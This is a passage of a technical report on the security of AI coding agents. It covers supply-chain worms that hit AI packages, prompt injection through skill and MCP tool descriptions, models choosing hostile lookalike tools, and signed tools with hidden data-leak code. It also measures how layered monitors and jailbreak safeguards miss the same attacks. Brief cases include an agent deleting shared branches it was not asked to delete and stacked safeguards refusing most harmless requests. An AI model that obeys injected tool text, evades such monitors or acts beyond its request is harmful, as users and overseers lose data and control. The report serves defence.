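npm's staged publishing, which holds a new release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, could also have interrupted both attacks. BoostSecurity says it would have stopped the automated publishing at Red Hat. It would have held the TanStack packages too, though a maintainer who had just merged a change and was expecting a release might have approved them. The feature is optional, and consumers can't turn it on for the projects they depend on.

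### AI software among the victims

The TanStack worm infected several packages that developers use to build AI systems. Kurmi's list includes Mistral AI's official client libraries, a software development kit for agents from the automation company UiPath, several MCP packages, and guardrails-ai, a library that checks model inputs and outputs. Wiz's list for the Red Hat attack includes three more MCP packages.

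The worm also searched more than 100 file locations on developers' computers for credentials, including those of AI tools, and added itself to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code so that it would run again. In the Red Hat attack, the compromised account added files to ordinary development branches so that opening the project in either program would run malicious code. BoostSecurity points out that withdrawing the npm packages left these files in place.

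Claude Code's trust prompt helps when someone opens a stranger's project, but a developer at Red Hat would have had little reason to distrust a colleague's branch.

OpenAI doesn't say whether a person or a coding agent installed the package on its employees' devices. This makes little difference to the outcome, because the malicious code runs during installation either way.

### The LiteLLM compromise

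LiteLLM is a gateway that lets applications and agents call models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, before PyPI quarantined them. The packages collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from the machines they were installed on. Developers who hadn't chosen LiteLLM could also be affected, because agent frameworks and MCP servers could install it as a dependency.

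According to both LiteLLM and PyPI, a compromised security scanner played a part in the attack. LiteLLM used the scanner, Trivy, to look for known vulnerabilities during its builds. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gave this as their "present understanding" while an outside investigation continued. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is more definite and attributes the malicious releases to a token exposed through an exploited Trivy dependency. Datadog's *Litellm And Telnyx Compromised On Pypi* (2026) links the attack to the compromise of Trivy five days earlier.

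Dholakia and Jaff list three weaknesses in LiteLLM's build: all steps shared one environment, that environment held long-lived publishing credentials, and LiteLLM had not pinned its version of Trivy. Trivy only needed to read the code, but it could also reach the credentials for releasing it. LiteLLM has since separated testing, scanning and publishing.

The LiteLLM attack is closer to the kind that provenance was designed to catch. LiteLLM's initial evidence suggested that the attackers had uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, outside the official build, so the packages would have had no provenance from LiteLLM's release workflow. But the project was still publishing with stored credentials and only began moving to trusted publishing afterwards. Its earlier releases therefore probably had no provenance either, so users would have had no reason to find its absence suspicious. LiteLLM compared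 20 earlier releases with their source code and found that all of them matched.

Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because its build pins dependencies to specific versions. Waiting a day before installing the new release would have protected other users too.

### What a sandbox would have limited

A sandbox can limit what data a running malicious package finds and where it can send that data. The worm's main purpose was to steal credentials. In a sandbox that contained none, it would have had little to take and could not have published infected packages in the victim's name. Restricting write access would also have helped, since Unit 42 found that the TanStack version could delete a user's home folder if someone revoked a stolen GitHub token.

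Ordinary sandbox settings may not go that far. Claude Code's default sandbox would leave stored keys readable unless the user excluded them, so network limits would be the remaining barrier. The worm sent stolen data through the file servers of an encrypted messaging service. An egress rule that allowed only approved domains would have blocked this, since few coding agents have any reason to contact those servers. But Kurmi found that the worm also used GitHub's interface. Many coding agents need GitHub, and a rule that approved the whole domain would have let that traffic through, as Anthropic's rule did in the Claude Cowork leak.

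Some programs need secrets to work. A model gateway needs keys for the companies whose models it calls, and a release build needs permission to publish. An operator can restrict such a program to the keys and destinations it requires. The malicious LiteLLM versions sent their data to an address that only resembled one of LiteLLM's own, so an exact list of approved destinations would have stopped the transfer.

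A sandbox also doesn't stop malicious code from leaving in the agent's work. The agent could add an infected library to a project, and a colleague might then install the project on an unprotected machine. The files planted in Red Hat's branches contained their malicious code and needed no network connection to start it. If an agent opened such a branch inside a sandbox that held no credentials, the code would have little to steal, but the files could still run with full access when a developer opened the branch outside the sandbox.

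## Verifying the tools, plugins and skills an agent loads

The attacks on TanStack, Red Hat and LiteLLM all relied on malicious code, but an attacker who targets an agent's extensions may need only a few sentences. A skill is mostly written instructions for the model. An MCP server gives each tool a name, a description and a schema listing the inputs it accepts, and the model uses all three to choose and call tools. A hostile sentence in a skill or a tool definition is a prompt injection, and it is hard to tell from legitimate text because the model is supposed to act on what it reads there.

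Build attestation doesn't address this problem. An unaltered skill has a valid signature even if it contains an instruction to send private files to a stranger.

Remote tools are harder to verify. A user can keep one version of a local MCP server and check its digest, but the operator of a remote server can replace the program behind it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol has no built-in way to check whether a tool has changed since the user approved it. In one of its scenarios, a security team audits a server, and weeks later an attacker who has broken into the server adds hostile instructions to the description of its file-reading tool.

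Someone deciding whether to trust an extension therefore has four things to find out, and each needs a different mechanism.

| Question | Mechanism | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who published it? | A signature or provenance, compared with the expected publisher | Whether the publisher is honest and careful |
| Is it the version someone reviewed? | A pinned digest or commit, compared with what actually arrived | Anything the extension downloads later |
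| Is the program answering now the approved one? | A digest check for a local program, or fresh evidence from a remote machine | Whether the approved program is safe |
| Does it do what it says? | Analysis of its code and text, trial runs, or limits on the data it receives | Hidden behaviour that the analysis and trials miss |

### Who published an extension

MCP doesn't require servers to prove who runs them. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes an addition to the protocol in which a server publishes an attestation document at a fixed address on its site. The host, the application that runs the agent, checks that the document describes an MCP server and is signed with a key it trusts. Public servers don't publish these documents yet, so for now the host would rely on a locally signed statement. Each organisation would still have to decide which keys to trust, and that may be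 harder than running the checks.

Even a familiar package name can be misleading if several registries use it. If an attacker publishes a package in a public registry under the same name as one in a company's private registry, the company's software might install the attacker's copy. In 2021 a researcher demonstrated this attack, called dependency confusion, against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations. The usual defence is a setting that specifies which registry to use. If the setting is wrong, nothing in the installed package shows where it came from.

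*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* proposes a second signature to fill this gap. The publisher signs the package, and the registry adds its own signature when it accepts it. Each consumer lists which registry is responsible for which names and records that registry's key. The installer then rejects any package that lacks the right registry's signature. None of the eight package systems the paper compares has all the parts of this design. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET software, comes close, but its registry signatures are optional and its installer doesn't enforce them by default.

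The design assumes that attackers haven't broken into the registry or stolen any keys, and it doesn't deal with lookalike names. A registry signature would not have exposed the malicious Red Hat packages either, because the attackers published them in the right registry.

### When the model picks the wrong provider's tool

An agent connected to several MCP servers may find two tools that seem to do the same job. MCP requires tool names to be unique within a server but not across servers. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) measured how often a model picks a tool from the wrong server.

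The experiment used one legitimate server with a tool that fetches a dataset and stores it, and one hostile server with a competing tool. The hostile tool's name, description and inputs varied across twelve combinations. For each combination, five models received ten versions of the same request, five times each, for 50 trials per model. The table shows how often the models chose the hostile tool in five of the combinations.

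| Hostile tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3.7 Max | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, compatible inputs | 0% | 12% | 28% | 40% | 60% |
| Same name and description, compatible inputs | 6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Different name, official-sounding description, compatible inputs | 0% | 4% | 50% | 20% | 42% |

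A copied name had little effect by itself. The models mostly chose the hostile tool when it also accepted the inputs the task needed. Three models chose a complete copy every time, even though half the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. A rule against duplicate names would not solve the problem, because some models also chose a tool with an unrelated name whose description made it sound officially approved. When Anbiaee and colleagues repeated that test with five different names, GPT-5.4 chose the hostile tool 24.8% of the time on average, up from 4%, and DeepSeek V3 chose it 69.6% of the time, up from 50%.

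Claude Sonnet 5 rarely chose the full copy because it asked the user what to do in the other 94% of trials. Asking is much safer than choosing silently, but the user might see two tools with the same name and description and have no better basis for choosing than the model did.

The study used one simple task and one kind of client, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary use make this mistake. The study still shows why a host can't leave the choice of provider to the model. A signature on the hostile server would be valid and would name the attacker. The signature helps only if the host links each tool to a verified provider and checks that this is the provider the user meant.

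### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked pin

A plugin is a bundle of skills, tools or other extensions that users install together, often from an online marketplace. To stop a plugin from changing after review, a marketplace can pin it to one commit, identified by a 40-character string. The agent should then install exactly that version.

On 17 September 2026 the security company Air Security (AIR) disclosed that four popular coding agents did not reliably verify the plugins they installed. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different code, and the agent's record would still show the approved version.

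The missing step is equivalent to the digest check in ordinary package verification. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix is one line of code that makes the agent stop if it has received anything other than the pinned commit.

The attacker would need control of the plugin's repository, which is plausible. AIR had previously reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents. A dishonest author or a stolen account would also be enough. The victim only needed to have a pinned plugin installed. The malicious code would then run with the victim's access to files and company systems.

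AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem because the agent, not the marketplace, uses the pin to install code. AIR has a commercial interest, since it sells a marketplace and a filter for agent extensions and says they protected its customers. But two of the four developers changed their software in response, which supports AIR's account of the flaw.

| Agent | Response by late September 2026 |
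|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not fix a product it was retiring |

The developers told their users little about the flaw. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found that OpenAI's list of changes mentions the new check, but Anthropic's notes for the fixed version cover connection problems, scrolling and plugin loading speed, but not the flaw. A day after the disclosure, none of the four companies had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no number in CVE, the public catalogue that many organisations use to decide what to update. A company that relied on release notes or the catalogue could have kept running a vulnerable version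 without knowing it.

GitHub's documentation describes a pinned Copilot plugin as unaffected by later changes to its repository. An administrator who read it and saw the right commit in the marketplace's records would reasonably have thought that the protection worked. Digital Matters advises organisations to control who can add plugin sources and to know which repositories their pins refer to.

A correctly enforced pin is useful only if someone has examined the pinned version. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes tying a skill's test results to digests of its files, so that any change to the skill cancels its approval. In the test, several agents repeatedly propose destructive actions, such as deleting old files or overwriting records, and the skill has to pass every round. This mainly tests whether the permission gate stops agents that are trying to do damage. A skill that gives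 bad advice or misuses a permitted action might still pass.

### Checking a remote server at the time of the call

Pinning doesn't help with a remote server, because the user never receives the program. Logging in to the server doesn't help either. OAuth, a common standard for giving one program access to another, establishes that an agent may use a service but not what software the service is running.

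*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to update a support ticket. After the login but before the update, the provider might return to an older, vulnerable version of its program or send the request through an undisclosed third party. The agent's permission would still be valid, and the replies might look normal.

Their design checks the server's software again for each risky call:

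1. A verifier examines evidence of what the provider's machine is running and signs the result.
2. An issuer combines this result with the agent's permission in a lease, a short-lived authorisation for one call. The lease specifies the expected program, the tool, the permitted inputs and how recent the evidence must be. Nobody can use a copied lease without the original sender's key.
3. A gate on the provider's side compares the lease with the call and the running program just before the tool acts. If anything differs, it refuses the call.

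A check gives less protection the longer before the call it is made. In one experiment, the team simulated attacks that changed the program between the check and the call. The gate stopped all of them when it accepted only evidence less than 50 milliseconds old, 60% when the limit was half a second, and none when it was five seconds. The exact figures depend on the delays built into the test, but they show why approving a server once, when the agent first connects, gives little protection later in a session.

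Ding and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and ran 190 attacks against each version. The complete system blocked them all. Without the checks on the provider's program, 30 attacks got through, and without the limit on the age of the evidence, 20 did.

A separate test with agent tasks gives weaker evidence that checking the remote program helps. The complete system blocked all six kinds of attack, but a simpler one that checked only the details and order of each call blocked five of them without examining the server's software. The extra checks added little delay in this test, raising the time within which 95% of normal calls finished from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds.

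These results come from a prototype. The team wrote its own attacks, ran everything locally and, in the main experiments, simulated the evidence from the provider's machine, so real attestation hardware could add more delay. The design also needs the provider's cooperation, because the gate runs on the provider's side and every request must pass through it. It could protect users if an attacker took over the provider's application or an employee installed the wrong version, but a dishonest provider who controlled the gate could get around it.

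### Comparing an extension with its description

An extension's description can also be tested for accuracy. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compares skills' descriptions with what the skills can actually do. The system analyses a skill's code with fixed rules and uses a language model to help extract capabilities, such as reading files, using credentials or contacting the internet. It sorts the declared and actual capabilities into the same categories and lists the differences.

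They applied it to 49,943 skills from the registry of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and found at least one difference in 80.0% of them. Their system attributed 81.1% of the differences to developers' oversights and 18.9% to hostile intent. It also predicted that 5.0% of the skills, or about 2,500, contained multi-stage attacks.

When 80% of skills have inaccurate descriptions, an inaccurate description is almost useless as a sign of malice. Rejecting every such skill would remove most of the registry, and reviewing them all by hand would mostly mean checking careless documentation. Comparing a skill's description with what it can do is more useful for setting permissions. If a skill for formatting text can also read credentials, an administrator can deny it that access without first deciding whether the developer meant any harm. But an accurate description doesn't make a skill safe, because a skill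 that declares network access can still send the wrong data.

Deliberately hidden behaviour is harder to find. For *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) wrote 52 versions of MCP tools that did their advertised jobs but contained hidden code for leaking data. All had valid signatures from the expected publisher. After the team disguised what the code did, a code scan flagged only one of the 52. A trial run of three calls to each tool flagged 28. In many of the others, the hidden code did not run during the trial, for example because it was triggered only by a particular marker in a document. Wu and colleagues used different checks, but any short trial can miss code that does not run straight away.

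### When verified tools leak data together

An attestation describes one component, so it doesn't reveal dangers that come from giving an agent a combination of tools. Suppose one tool can read a company's salary records and another can post to its public blog. Both come from known publishers, match their reviewed versions and work as described. An agent with both tools could still make the salaries public by passing the first tool's output to the second.

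This composition problem doesn't require a malicious tool. In six of Aun and colleagues' test runs, the agent leaked protected data by forwarding a tool's reply to someone who should not have seen it, and the same leak occurred with the harmless version of the tool.

Hidden code makes the problem worse. In the team's main example, an agent uses a text-recognition tool on several documents. The tool is allowed to send invoices, but not salary sheets, to an outside service. Its hidden code keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call and adds it to a later request that should contain only an invoice. The signature is valid, the destination is on the approved list, and each call looks normal.

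The team tested this tool against MCPGuard-Dynamic, software from Meta that limits which files and destinations an MCP server can reach. Its strongest configurations blocked every attempt to contact an unapproved destination, but the salary data leaked through the approved service in all three trials of each of its seven configurations. Aun and colleagues don't regard this as a bug, because the software is meant to control where a tool can send data, not which data it sends. The Claude Cowork leak also went through an approved destination.

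Two tools can also leak data together. In another test, one server left data where a second could find it, and the second included the data in its own authorised requests. Each step was harmless by itself. Restarting both servers before every call didn't prevent the leak.

Systems that label data, such as CaMeL, are better suited to this problem because they follow data from one tool to the next. But CaMeL labels a tool's reply mainly according to the tool and the current call. Aun and colleagues built a tool that repeated a private email from an earlier call, and CaMeL labelled the reply public and allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient. This failure can happen only if an administrator has declared that the tool has no side effects, which they might well do for a signed tool from a trusted publisher.

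The team's own defence, germline execution, limits the data each run of a tool receives. It starts the tool in a clean process that never receives user data, then makes temporary copies of that process for each call. If a call involves an invoice and a salary sheet, one copy receives only the invoice and can contact the outside service. Another receives both documents and returns its result to the agent, but its requests never reach the service. The system deletes both copies after the call. Hidden code still runs, but the copy that can contact the service has no salary data to leak.

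The team ran 51 attack cases three times against six set-ups.

| Protection | Runs in which data leaked, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, plus data labels | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, plus a new process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| One clean copy per call, holding all the data | 9 (5.9%) |
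| Germline execution, with data divided between copies | 0 |

The team wrote every attack to pass the signature check, so the first row doesn't measure how often signed tools leak data in practice. The differences between the rows are more informative. Limits on files and destinations prevented more than half of the remaining leaks, and starting a new process for every call prevented most of the rest. In a further test with 91 attacks generated by a language model, Germline execution stopped all of them. A list of approved destinations stopped all 71 that contacted an attacker's server but none of the 20 that used an approved destination.

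Ordinary tools continued to work. Four official MCP servers gave the same results as before in 780 calls, apart from the time reported by a clock. The median time per call rose from 1.2–18.4 milliseconds to 39.0–110.3 milliseconds, a delay that few users would notice beside the time a model takes to respond.

Germline execution depends on someone labelling the data correctly and deciding who may see it, which could be a lot of work in a large company. It protects only against leaks, so a malicious tool could still send a harmful command to a service it has permission to use.

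It also protects local tools much better than remote ones, because a user can't make clean copies of a program on someone else's server. For remote tools, the system has to assume the worst about what a reply might contain. This stopped a remote tool from leaking two protected items in one test, but it also blocked three public posts by a harmless remote tool, while ordinary labels blocked one.

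## Whether the layers fail independently

None of the detectors, gates or signature checks described so far is reliable enough to use alone. The national agencies therefore advise organisations to use several mechanisms, and Anthropic also wants defences to overlap. The usual reasoning is that several imperfect layers give strong protection because an attack has to get past all of them. The protection is weaker if the layers miss the same attacks.

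### The multiplication argument

Suppose an input detector misses 10% of attacks and an action gate misses 17%. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss an attack is 0.10 × 0.17, or 1.7%. For k layers with miss rates m₁ to m_k, the rule is

chance that all layers miss = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_k

The layers are independent if an attack that gets past the detector is no more likely than any other to get past the gate. They are not independent if they share a blind spot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives the example of two classifiers that both fail to parse Telugu written in Latin letters. An input that fools one model may also fool a judge from the same model family. In the worst case, the gate misses everything the detector missed, and the pair misses 10% of attacks, the same as the detector alone.

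*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) gives a formula for the cases in between. If k checkers each miss a share p of the problems, and ρ measures how closely their misses are correlated (from 0 for independent to 1 for identical), then

chance that all miss = pᵏ + ρ(p − pᵏ)

Three checkers that each miss 20% of problems would together miss 0.8% if they were independent, and 20% if they always missed the same problems. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.8% to 2.7%. The paper's simulations match the formula, but they don't show how correlated real checkers are.

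*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses layered protection at particle physics experiments, points out that when each layer is good, a small common cause can dominate the combined failure rate. For example, two independent layers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 0.01%. If one attack in a thousand exploits a weakness that both layers share, the combined rate rises to about 0.11%, eleven times as much. Improving either layer against other attacks would hardly change that figure.

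### Five gates and 1,119 actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) tested the assumption of independence on agents' actions. Yang gave five gates the same 1,119 proposed tool calls, such as shell commands and changes to cloud settings. The gates should have blocked 560 of them, allowed 379 and given a warning for the other 180. Yang counted misses among the 560 and false alarms among the 379.

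One gate was a set of 174 rules that each search an action's text for a pattern. The other four were language-model judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Each gate could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. Yang hid the written description of each case from the judges because it often revealed the answer.

The table shows two pairs of gates. It counts a request for human review as a catch.

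| Pair | Missed separately | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (about 8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (about 6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Opus missed 59 of the 560 actions. The rules missed 7 of those 59, or 12%, which is close to their miss rate on all the actions. Haiku missed 29 of the 59, or 49%, almost five times its usual rate. If one judge missed an action, the other was therefore much more likely to miss it too, but the rules were not.

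### Counting equivalent layers

Yang turns these results into a number of equivalent layers, which is how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For two layers, g is the square root of the product of those rates.

For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119. The joint miss rate is 7/560, or 0.0125, so n = −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.06. The pair worked about as well as two independent layers. The small excess over 2 could easily be due to chance.

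For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.052, so n = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32. The second judge therefore counted as about a third of an independent layer.

Complete overlap gives n = 1 only when the layers have equal miss rates. Otherwise the minimum n is above 1, because the joint miss rate can't exceed that of the better layer. The minimum is 1.06 for the rules and Opus, but it can be much higher when one layer is far weaker, so a high n can reflect unequal miss rates as well as independence.

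The other pairs followed the same pattern. Whichever way Yang counted requests for review, the rules combined with any one judge were equivalent to 1.80 to 2.13 layers, and two judges were equivalent to 1.21 to 1.57. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. In a separate comparison on 431 actions, GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model were equivalent to only 1.26 layers.

For larger stacks, multiplying the layers' miss rates can greatly underestimate how often every layer misses the same action. If requests for review count as misses, all four judges missed the same 19 actions. Adding the rules cut the shared misses to 2, or one action in 280, whereas multiplying the five miss rates would have predicted about one in 26,000. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

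The judges may have failed together because some actions are hard for any model to assess. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study of other agent decisions in which 14 competent systems made most of their errors in the same 141 situations. The judges may also share ways of reasoning that lead to the same mistakes. Yang couldn't separate these explanations. Difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it.

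### Why a more accurate layer may add nothing

Yang measured what a gate would add to a stack, which the gate's own miss rate doesn't show. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang found the dangerous actions that all three had missed and counted how many of them an added layer caught. The totals below combine all four groups, so the same action can count more than once. A request for review counts as a miss.

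| Layer added to three judges | Missed when used alone | Extra catches across the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules plus a pack for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The cloud pack cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but the stack as a whole caught no more actions, because judges had already caught the ones the pack added. A company using rules alone would benefit from the pack, but one that also used three judges would pay to maintain it without getting any additional protection on these cases.

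The list of forbidden patterns missed almost everything but caught a few actions that the judges had missed. These few catches don't justify choosing a weak layer, since the full set of rules caught far more of what the judges missed. A new layer is useful if it catches what the existing ones miss, and testing the new layer alone can't measure this.

### When a gate asks a person

GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review, far more than any other gate. If these requests for review count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the actions and was easily the best judge. If they count as misses, its miss rate rises to 9.8%, close to that of the other judges.

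Yang found that this choice changed five conclusions. For instance, GPT-5.5 seemed to add 21 catches to those of the three Claude judges, but 8 of these were requests for review. The choice also made GPT-5.5's misses look less correlated with those of other judges.

It is reasonable to count a gate's request for approval as a catch only if a person will answer it and decide correctly. Yang had no data on this. Anthropic's paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through, although someone who received fewer and more suspicious requests might do better. An unattended agent may have nobody to ask. Anyone who publishes a miss rate should therefore state what happens to the actions a gate refers to a person.

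### Limits of the independence result

Yang's finding about rules and judges is less certain than the finding that judges fail together. Formal tests did not establish that the rules and judges were independent. For three of the four pairs, the data were too sparse to pass the main test even if the misses had been perfectly independent.

The rules also had an advantage on two of the three sets of test cases, because the developers tuned them on one set and added missing rules after seeing another. The rules and all three sets come from Yang's AgentTrust project. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of those two sets, but 52.9% in the third, which covered areas such as cloud services that the rules weren't designed for. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what another layer misses, even if the two fail independently.

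Yang also ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts that another team had collected. The rules missed 77% of them and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On a scale where 0 means the misses overlap completely and 1 means they are independent, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The judges' misses overlapped more with one another than with the rules' misses, but a rules-and-judge pair was still only about halfway to independence.

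None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the gates, and the cases were written examples, not actions from real attacks. An attacker who knew the rules could write a harmful action that matched none of them, leaving only the judges to catch it. The measured independence could disappear in such an attack.

The study tested only action gates, not input detectors, anomaly monitors or attestation. It therefore can't show whether the two main layers in Claude Code's auto mode, the prompt injection probes and the action classifier, miss the same attacks. The two layers receive different inputs, which should reduce the overlap, but an attack could be designed to evade both.

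### Attacking an assembled stack

One other study, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), measured joint failures, this time with an adaptive attacker. It tested seven safeguards meant to stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests. An automated attacker, designed with knowledge of the safeguards, searched for wording that would get past them. The main tests used Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected model.

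A guard model, which classifies requests and replies, cut attack success from 74% to 3% by itself. Adding the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed then removed the guard model to test the other six together.

| Six safeguards without the guard model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Best safeguard alone | 65% |
| Estimate for the stack, from separate tests | 47% |
| Stack attacked as a whole | 57% |

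The six together did better than the best one alone, but the improvement was less than half of what was expected. None of the four pairs that the researchers attacked as a unit did better than its stronger member.

The strength of a safeguard also depended on the attack method. A different method succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the original, and used one-thirtieth of the search effort. An organisation that tested only the original method would have greatly overestimated the strength of its main layer.

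Combining the safeguards also produced more false alarms. Tested separately, the seven refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them, but together they refused 83. No single safeguard had refused the additional 23. Some safeguards changed the prompt or the way the chatbot produced its reply, which affected what the others did. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, chosen to provoke mistaken refusals, all seven together refused 398.

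These were old, small chatbots without tools, so the percentages are a poor guide to agents. But layers around an agent can interact in similar ways. A warning from an input detector may change the agent's next action, and a blocked call may lead it to try another route. Yang's gates judged fixed actions and couldn't affect one another, so that study couldn't detect such interactions. Yang concludes that developers need to test the assembled stack, as do Alotaibi and Ahmed.

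Such tests also need to record which layer stopped each attack. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, points out that a single attack success rate combines attacks the model refused with attacks other software blocked. Han separates four outcomes: the model refuses, it starts and then stops, it tries to complete the attack but other software blocks it, or the attack succeeds. If the model refuses every test attack, the developer learns little about whether the outer layer works.

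### Which layers could have detected each failure

Multiplying miss rates also assumes that every layer has a chance to detect the attack. A signature check can't detect a misleading email, so its miss rate for that attack is 100% and including it doesn't lower the combined miss rate. Chu (2026) reviews 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and argues formally that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Many real attacks cross several layers, so more controls have a chance to detect them.

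Darapaneni and colleagues use made-up detection rates to illustrate how a layer can help greatly against one attack and hardly at all against another. In their example, a model, an input classifier and an output filter together reduce the success rate of direct prompt injection to 6%. Indirect injection still succeeds 42% of the time, mainly because the classifier checks the user's request but not the documents the system retrieves. Adding a separate, unprivileged model to read those documents reduces this to 4.2%.

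The table applies this reasoning to failures described in earlier sections. Entries marked "Observed" report what happened in the case or in a relevant test. The others are inferences from the information each kind of tool receives. A trace monitor in the table may also use sensors on the machine.

| Case | Boundary | Input detector | Action gate | Trace monitor | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
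| Claude Cowork sent files through an approved domain | Missed (observed) | Could detect the planted text | Could question the unrequested upload | Unlikely, as the request looked normal | Nothing to detect |
| Employee pasted a phishing prompt | Missed as configured (observed) | Unlikely, as the text came from the user | Missed in a similar test (observed) | Could detect a credential file read before an upload | Nothing to detect |
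| Project settings ran before the user agreed | Missed (observed) | Nothing to detect, as the model had not read anything | Nothing to detect, as the agent made no call | Could detect the new process | Nothing to detect |
| Agent deleted shared branches after misreading a request | Missed (observed) | Nothing to detect | Caught 83% of overeager actions in a test (observed) | Could detect an unusual deletion | Nothing to detect |
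| TanStack's official build published malware | Could limit theft | Nothing to detect | Could check only the install command | Could detect unusual file and network activity | Accurate provenance, no warning (observed) |
| Red Hat's workflow published malware from temporary branches | Could limit theft | Nothing to detect | Could check only the install command | Could detect unusual file and network activity | Recorded the branch, but npm accepted it (observed) |
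| Attackers uploaded malicious LiteLLM versions | Could block the unfamiliar destination | Nothing to detect | Could check only the install command | Could detect unusual file and network activity | Unlikely, without earlier provenance to compare |
| Plugin4Shell let plugins change despite a pin | Could limit the new code | Could detect hostile text in a changed skill | Could check the agent's later calls | Could detect new behaviour | Agents did not check the pin (observed) |
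| Signed tool leaked salary data in a test | Missed (observed) | Nothing to detect | Unlikely, as each call looked normal | Unlikely, unless it tracked the data | Valid signature, no warning (observed) |

An input detector could have found planted text in at most two of the nine cases, and in one of those only if the attacker had put such text in the plugin. There was nothing for attestation to check in the first four cases. An organisation with all five kinds of tool would therefore have had fewer than five chances to detect each failure.

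The table makes boundaries look worse than they are because it includes only known failures. An attack that a sandbox stops on the first attempt rarely becomes a published case. A boundary can also limit damage without detecting the attack, as a sandbox without credentials would have done against the TanStack worm.

A better version of an existing layer could have prevented some failures. For the Plugin4Shell flaw, completing the pin check was much simpler than adding a monitor.

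### What another layer costs

An extra layer is less useful when its failures correlate with those of existing layers, but it can still help. Adding Haiku to Opus cut the number of missed actions in Yang's test from 59 to 29, which might make the second model worth adding where a mistake would be serious. A different kind of layer can help more, as the rules did when they caught 17 of the 19 actions that all four judges had missed. Each added layer also has drawbacks.

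Delay is the easiest drawback to predict. If checks run one after another, the agent waits for all of them. Matching text against a list of rules takes very little time, while a language-model judge needs another model call. Running the fast checks first helps when they block an action, but harmless actions must still pass every check. Running checks at the same time shortens the wait but uses the slower ones even when a fast one would have blocked the action.

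False alarms add up when any layer can block an action. If the false alarms are independent and the layers have false positive rates f₁ to f_k, then

combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_k)

Five layers that each flag 2% of harmless actions would together flag 9.6% if their errors were independent. In Yang's main test, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku wrongly flagged 16, 4 and 18 of the 379 harmless actions. Blocking every action flagged by at least one of the three would wrongly block 18 to 38 actions (4.7% to 10.0%), depending on how much their errors overlapped.

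If any one layer can block an action, layers that make different mistakes catch more attacks together but also interrupt more harmless work. A developer can instead require two layers to agree before blocking, as the two stages of auto mode's classifier do, but this lets more dangerous actions through.

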